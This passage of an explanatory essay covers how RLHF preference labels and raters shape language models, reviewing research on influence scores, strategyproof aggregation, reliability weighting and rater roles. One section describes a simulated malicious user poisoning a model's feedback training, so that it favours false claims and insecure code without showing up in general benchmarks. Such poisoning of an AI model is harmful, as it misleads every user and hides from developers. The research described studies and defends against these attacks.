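The planted biases were artificial, but Min and colleagues also checked Anthropic's original labels. Of the 100 labels that the length test scored as most harmful, reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. The scores identify labels worth reviewing, but deleting every flagged label would also remove many reasonable choices. Nobody could add up the scores for each crowdworker because Anthropic's preference files have no rater identifiers.

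A further experiment tested whether influence scores could steer a non-expert towards an expert's judgments. Two simulated labelers, the expert "Alice" and the non-expert "Bob", judged answers by a weighted sum of the correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity scores that real raters had given for HelpSteer2. They differed only in their weights. Bob labeled 8,218 pairs, and Alice labeled 432 for validation. Min and colleagues used the influence scores to separate Bob's helpful labels from his harmful ones, then adjusted his weights to match the helpful ones.

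Across five versions of Bob, this raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Two simpler methods made both worse. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real labelers would probably not adjust to thousands of scores at once, and that experts and non-experts may also score the same quality differently. Alice's weights also penalised verbosity, so if a real Bob liked detailed answers, the procedure would train him out of that preference as well as any mistakes.

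### A rater who exaggerates

A rater who wants to influence the model can shift it further than one who answers honestly. Suppose ten raters contribute equally, and nine prefer long answers 47% of the time while the tenth prefers them 60% of the time. If all ten label honestly, the tuned policy from the earlier examples writes long answers 34% of the time. If the tenth rater always picks the long answer, that rises to 72%.

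In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem mathematically, without experiments on people or language models. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. They proved that two published methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that under one of them, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

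One of their examples has two labelers. If both are honest, the method chooses an answer worth 0.5 to each. If the first exaggerates, it chooses one worth 0.75 to the first and 0 to the second, so the total benefit falls from 1 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labelers, any method that completely prevents strategic labeling (a "strategyproof" method) can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. For a pool of 40, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or limit the choice to two fixed options. Like the result about a single strategic labeler, this bound is a worst case, and ordinary preference data may be much less extreme.

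They also propose a compromise based on medians. It fits a separate reward function to each labeler, takes the median weight that labelers give each feature of an answer, and chooses a policy that does well even if these estimates are somewhat wrong. The guarantees require that reward functions are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can vary each feature independently. Under these conditions, labelers could still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on that gain halves each time the number of labels per person quadruples.

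A median limits one person's influence. In the ten-rater example, it would be 40% however many labels the busy rater supplied. But a median can also fail to reflect a large minority. If four of the ten people sincerely preferred long answers 90% of the time, the median would still be 40%, although the average preference would be 60%.

### One user among thousands

Developers also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person's ratings can influence a model when many other people also rate it. They simulated a malicious user who could write prompts for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and rate its replies, but could not edit the replies or the training files.

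In one experiment, a malicious user supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. Afterwards, the model favoured false statements about invented things on 51% to 65% of test questions, up from 5% before. The test did not include the malicious prompts, so the change would have affected other users too. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

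Adding ordinary feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, 1,000 malicious examples mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model favoured the false headline from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, which cut the malicious user's share of the data from a third to about a tenth, the rate still rose from 32% to 73%. In another test, malicious feedback made the model favour insecure code.

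This seems to conflict with the evidence from crowd-written questions, where a person's share appeared to matter more than the number of examples they wrote. The likely explanation is that the ordinary feedback concerned unrelated subjects. The malicious user supplied a tenth of all the examples but nearly all of those about the false headline, so no other feedback contradicted it. An overall cap on contributions would not solve this problem, because a rater with 2% of a dataset could still supply every label on a rare medical condition.

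The experiments used one small model, a few false claims and no real users. For each question, Hilel and colleagues checked which of two answers the model gave a higher probability. These probabilities are easier to change than what the model writes unprompted. They note that commercial developers may already filter out the kind of feedback they tested. The original experiments used a single tuning method, but the conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also occurs with direct preference optimization.

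### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank finished models with the same Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used an approximation closely related to influence functions to find the most important votes, then removed them and recalculated the rankings exactly. The search can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum could be lower than the figures below.

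| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed to change the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of the versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

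These votes were real, but Huang and colleagues chose which to remove with hindsight, and they removed single votes rather than everything one person had contributed. The result shows that two unusual votes were enough to decide first place, but it doesn't show that a typical voter has that much power. It is also better evidence about close contests than about careless voters, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leader in a ranking of basketball teams. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions, but it also compares only six models, which may have been further apart.

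A change at the top of a leaderboard may matter little to users if the two leading models are almost equally good. But when a developer uses the ranking to pick one model for release, a tiny difference can determine which model is released and which is not.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

Instead of removing raters, developers can give some people's labels less weight. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each rater's reliability while tuning the language model. They assume that every pair has a correct preference, which a rater reports with probability η and reverses otherwise. If the current model gives the rater's chosen answer a probability p of being the correct one, the chance that the label is right is

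c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The method then repeats two steps. It adjusts the model, using c to set how closely the model follows each label, and updates each rater's η to the average c of that rater's labels.

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 30% chance. For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, c is 0.79, and for one with a reliability of 0.6, c is 0.39. The first rater's label therefore pulls the model towards the chosen answer about five times as strongly. Labels from a rater with a reliability of 0.5 have no effect, and labels from a rater below 0.5 push the model away from the chosen answer.

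Cao and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, whose training data came from 227 real raters. Compared with ordinary direct preference optimization, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3 8B from 39.3% to 44.4% and of Mistral 7B from 26.4% to 28.8%. A language model judges AlpacaEval 2, so the gains do not show that the tuned models suited the 227 raters, or people in general, any better. The method also helped on datasets without rater identifiers, where it treated all the labels as coming from one rater. Some of the improvement on MultiPref may therefore have come from discounting odd labels rather than from learning which raters were reliable.

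Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates on simulated raters, which they created by adding known amounts of error to copies of a dataset. The estimates closely followed the true values. The researchers also proved that the method finds each rater's true reliability under ideal conditions, one of which is that the model's probabilities already match the correct preferences.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the score gap between two items by each rater's competence, which runs from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for random clicking to −1 for someone who reverses the right answer. On about 250,000 real judgments of which of two faces was older, this raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. The dataset's makers had already removed spammers, which may explain the small gain. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers,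 methods that modelled competence did much better than those that ignored it. Their other real dataset contained comparisons of how difficult texts were to read. Both tasks had reference answers, so the experiments don't show what happens to sincere differences in taste.

### When an unusual taste counts as an error

The main objection to reliability weighting is that it may treat a minority's taste as incompetence. *NUTMEG* (2025) raises this objection to existing models of rater competence, which treat agreement as correct and disagreement as error. It proposes a model that reduces noise while keeping real disagreements between groups.

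The ten-rater example shows how this could happen. A method like RE-PO can explain the labels equally well in two ways. In the first, long answers are always correct, the busy rater is right 90% of the time, and the other nine are right 40% of the time. In the second, short answers are always correct, the busy rater is right 10% of the time, and the other nine are right 60% of the time. If the method starts by giving all ten the same high reliability and has no other evidence, the majority of the pooled labels decides between these explanations. When the busy rater supplies 40% of the labels, that majority favours long answers, so the method concludes that the other nine are wrong more often than right. When all ten supply equal shares, the majority favours short answers, and the method counts that same rater's labels in reverse.

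Real data would usually provide other evidence, because raters also compare answers that differ in accuracy, and someone who spots factual errors would earn a higher reliability estimate. But that single number per person would then reflect both skill and taste. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to incorrect labels.

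The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives each comparison its own weight, has the same weakness. It requires most comparisons to be reliable and reduces the weight of the minority that do not fit. If one person supplied most of the comparisons, the method could reduce the weight of everyone else's.

Reliability scores can also be unfair to raters who label few pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for MultiPref's raters, with some below 0.4. The low scores came mainly from people who had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Weighting raters by these scores would shift influence towards those who labeled the most, even if the others had been just as careful.

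The alternative is to compare raters with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking raters against experts works poorly because preference pairs usually have no true label, and propose monitoring each rater's consistency instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests weighting each rater's contribution to the training loss by how stable their answers are over time and across different wordings and orders. A rater with unusual but consistent preferences would score well on these measures.

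A rater can be consistently wrong, and checking consistency does not limit a busy rater's influence. If the ten raters judged the same pairs twice, with the same probabilities each time, the busy rater would repeat the same choice 82% of the time and the others 52%. Weighting labels by consistency would therefore give even more influence to the busy rater, who already supplied 40% of them.

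## What it would take for the labels to stand for human preferences

Caps, medians and reliability weights all change how much each rater counts, so a developer choosing among them has to decide whose preferences the labels should represent. Saying that a model has learned "human preferences" doesn't settle this, because the phrase can mean at least four things.

| Possible meaning | Evidence it needs |
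|---|---|
| The model predicts the raters who trained it | Accuracy on new choices by the same people |
| The model predicts similar raters | Accuracy on people who went through the same hiring and instruction but supplied no training data |
| The model predicts people in general | Accuracy on a random sample of the population, without the developer's screening, for each group as well as overall |
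| The model does what people would want on reflection | Choices that people still stand by later, after checking the facts and hearing objections |

InstructGPT's cross-validation supports the claims about these raters and similar ones. It provides little evidence about people the team would not have hired. PRISM's census-balanced US sample would suit a test of the claim about people in general, but its organisers used that sample to choose between finished models.

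Accuracy must be measured separately for each group because a high overall figure can hide complete failure for a minority. If 90% of people prefer a casual tone and 10% prefer a formal one, a model that always favours the casual answer correctly predicts 90% of choices overall but none of the minority's.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The InstructGPT team wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labelers, who supplied the example answers and rankings, and to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in the chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined what it was trained on.

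The team acknowledged that these customers were a poor substitute for the public. OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Customers may also have different goals from the people who use their products. A company might, for instance, want its users to spend as long as possible on its platform. Labelers could not see the context in which a prompt or answer would appear.

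The researchers claimed only that their method could align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, not that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also doubted that the average labeler was always the right target. For text that mainly affects a minority, they suggested giving more weight to labelers from that minority. When each labeler's influence depends on how many labels they contributed, those labelers get more weight only by chance.

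### What the raters are for

Whether 40 labelers are too few depends on why the developer is consulting them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne describes three roles raters can have. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population.

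Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since the researchers hired people who agreed with them. For this purpose, 40 labelers who choose exactly as the researchers would are as useful as 4,000, and easier to train. But researchers disagree with each other, so there may be no single judgment to extend. Labelers also rely on their own tastes where the instructions have gaps. If the researchers never decided how long answers should be, a labeler who did much of the work and liked long answers could shape the model without extending anyone else's judgment.

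Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for using larger groups to judge facts. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 39 is right about 90% of the time. The theorem applies only loosely to RLHF, where usually one person judges each pair and the reward model combines choices across similar pairs.

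Voters' errors are rarely independent, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*. Anything that affects all the voters, such as misleading evidence or a hot room, tends to make them go wrong together. In their revised theorem, larger groups are still more reliable, but reliability usually levels off below 100%.

Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of pairs. The other fifth contain a convincing falsehood, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. If the raters' remaining errors are independent, the majority does this well:

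| Raters judging each pair | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 39 | 80% |
| 3,999 | 80% |

Adding thousands of raters with the same blind spot barely improves the labels. Correcting the remaining errors requires people with different knowledge, or better tools, such as the search engines that Skywork's raters had to use. A pool of 40 can therefore be adequate for factual questions if its members are competent and don't make the same mistakes.

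Discussion between raters can help or hurt. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which voters copy an opinion leader with a fixed probability. A very large group still approaches certainty only if that probability is below

1 − 1/(2p)

where p is a voter's accuracy when judging alone. For voters who are right 75% of the time, the limit is one-third. Above it, a large majority will follow the leader even when the leader is wrong. In a labeling project, the leader might be a researcher who answers questions in the chat room. Discussion can also make people more competent by giving them better information, so a chat room is not necessarily a mistake.

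To learn what a community prefers, a developer needs a representative pool of raters. Forty randomly chosen people can give a rough estimate, which may be good enough for some decisions. Hiring only people who agree with the researchers would undermine the estimate, a mismatch Coyne calls "self-defeat". The developer could instead ask raters what most people in their community would think. A few raters who judge this well might be enough, but the developer would need a real sample of the community to identify them.

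A pool of 40 is hardest to defend under the authority model. Coyne compares raters in this role to a "mini-legislature", which needs random or representative membership and designers who accept its decisions. Even a random sample of 40 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and a 45% chance for a group that makes up 2%.

The size of the pool matters less, however, than how raters are chosen and instructed. InstructGPT's labelers were not a random sample, and they followed the researchers' instructions. Hiring 4,000 people the same way would not give them any more right to decide for the public. Unequal workloads would also undermine a representative pool. About half of WebGPT's labels came from five of its 56 contractors, and few people would accept a legislature with votes divided that way.

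Public descriptions can obscure which role the raters had. Coyne warns that a developer might appear to share responsibility with independent raters while keeping most of the control. Calling a trained team's labels "human preferences" could give that impression, even if nobody intends it.

### How much the instructions leave open

Even raters who are supposed to extend the designers' judgment must often use their own. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. A reply to a worried patient, for instance, might need to be accurate, refer the patient to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. If no reply is best on all three, the rater decides which aim matters most by choosing one.

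To measure this latitude, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules. They used pairs of replies from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which reply followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

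Where the principles favored only one reply, human raters chose the other in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, the rate was 14% to 20%, depending on whether the raters were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too harsh, because Anthropic's raters had not worked from this list of principles and random slips might explain many of the choices.

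GPT-4o is also an imperfect standard. On the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6% of the time, compared with under 1% for GPT-4o itself. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that raters had a lot of latitude than that they misused it.

When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful, being obedient or protecting free speech, though no principle won every time. These priorities came from the raters' own choices. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), raters have "enormous power" over how an AI system behaves. Without rater identifiers, it is difficult to tell whether these priorities were common across the pool or came mainly from its busiest members.

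A model may also fail to adopt its raters' priorities. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the Anthropic data, and these ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The two language models tuned on those reward models' scores differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs, slightly more than before tuning. Unrelated rankings would differ on about 50%. If this result holds more widely, even perfectly representative labels would not guarantee a model that acts on them. But the researchers tested the language models by asking them to judge pairs of replies, and did not examine replies the models wrote themselves. Small language models can be poor judges, so their own replies might follow the raters' priorities more closely.

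### Whether the answers are preferences at all

A rater may have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

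Ghafouri and colleagues counted a rater as inconsistent if they scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 36% of the PluriHarms cases they examined. For PRISM, they report rates of 20% and 55%, based on very different numbers of pairs. One PRISM participant scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

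Some of these differences may be reasonable. PRISM participants rated up to four opening answers side by side, so a score could depend on the other answers shown. In four of the seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts, the two prompts differed in substance, such as how graphic a description of animal abuse the user wanted. The other three pairs are cleaner evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests in each pair to be equivalent. On those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

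They used a different measure to study the effect on group verdicts. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

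The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for that step. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two results, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7%.

Even 11% would be a substantial change, but it is unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the panel stricter. The ratio may also penalise raters who make careful distinctions. A person who scores every prompt about child safety at 95 looks more consistent than one who scores a parent's question lower than a predator's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

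The choice of prompts also made changes of verdict more likely. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle of their harm scale, where a small shift in scores can reverse a majority. The result therefore does not show how often filtering would change the verdict in an ordinary dataset.

Repeating some items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add only $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Small pools have an advantage here, because that many repeats is easy for 40 people who each label hundreds of items but would nearly double the work of a typical PRISM participant.

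Repeated ratings cannot show whether raters understand the question in the same way. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to particular items.

### What people would want on reflection

A person can have a stable preference and later regret acting on it. For example, someone with a worrying symptom may prefer a soothing answer today and wish next month that the model had told them to see a doctor. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the preferences people reveal through their choices may be underspecified, misinformed or harmful, or may have adapted to their circumstances. Clear instructions do not solve this, because *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people's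 intentions can also be faulty.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard called reflective endorsement, which is how much a person still supports what happened, judged by their later preferences. Endorsement is low if the person would now prefer a change that was readily available at the time. The result depends on when researchers ask, since people may change their minds again.

Another approach encourages people to reflect before their preferences are used. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model guides people through a dialogue about their values. The reasoning is that people often form preferences about unfamiliar situations through reflection, so a quick choice may come before the preference has formed.

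Researchers could combine these ideas to test preference data. Raters would choose between two answers, then return weeks later, check the facts, read the best case for the answer they had rejected, and choose again. Researchers would then see whether the reward model predicted the second choices as accurately as the first. Each rater should reconsider alone, to avoid deferring to a colleague.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Agreeing on the standards would require broad participation, but a small pool of trained raters might be enough to apply them to thousands of answers.

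### Where 40 people are enough

The best defence of small pools is that people share many basic judgments. Nearly everyone prefers working code to broken code, and an answer that attempts the task to one that ignores it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Even on PluriHarms' mostly borderline prompts, Li and colleagues found that features of the prompt explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings, compared with 2% for raters' backgrounds and psychological traits. Allowing the traits to interact raised the raters' share to 7%. Personal differences could still be large, because the measured traits may miss what matters about a person.

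Training strengthens the defence where an answer can be checked. The defence holds best for arithmetic, programming, factual questions and explicit instructions, such as a request for exactly three examples. It also holds when one answer is much worse than the other, whatever the subject.

The strongest objection concerns questions on which informed people disagree, especially how to respond to requests that a model might refuse. In MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that 20% of the disagreements they examined involved a choice between two kinds of refusal. In another case, the user requested acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected the idea while the other listed methods. Training raters could make them agree on which answer to choose, but only by teaching them the developer's view.

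The objection also applies to factual questions, because raters can miss the same errors. If none of the 40 raters notices that a medical claim is outdated, their agreement is no evidence that it is true. The defence therefore requires both that a right answer exists and that the raters can find it.

Coyne recommends different roles for raters on different kinds of question. Applied to a pool of 40, his examples give these results:

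| Question | Role of the raters | Is a pool of 40 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, if they are competent and their errors are largely independent |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension of the designers' judgment | Yes, if the designers have decided what they want |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | For a rough estimate, if the 40 are a random sample of that community |
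| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority to decide | Hard to defend, especially if the developer chose them for agreement |

The election question has a factual answer, but Coyne treats the decision to give or withhold it as one that needs democratic input.

A single comparison often mixes several of these questions. One medical answer may give the correct dose in a cold tone, while the other is warm but less accurate. If the rater records only an overall choice, the developer cannot tell which difference decided it. Coyne therefore proposes collecting separate judgments from raters chosen for each purpose. To combine the scores, the developer would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone, and whose judgment should settle that.
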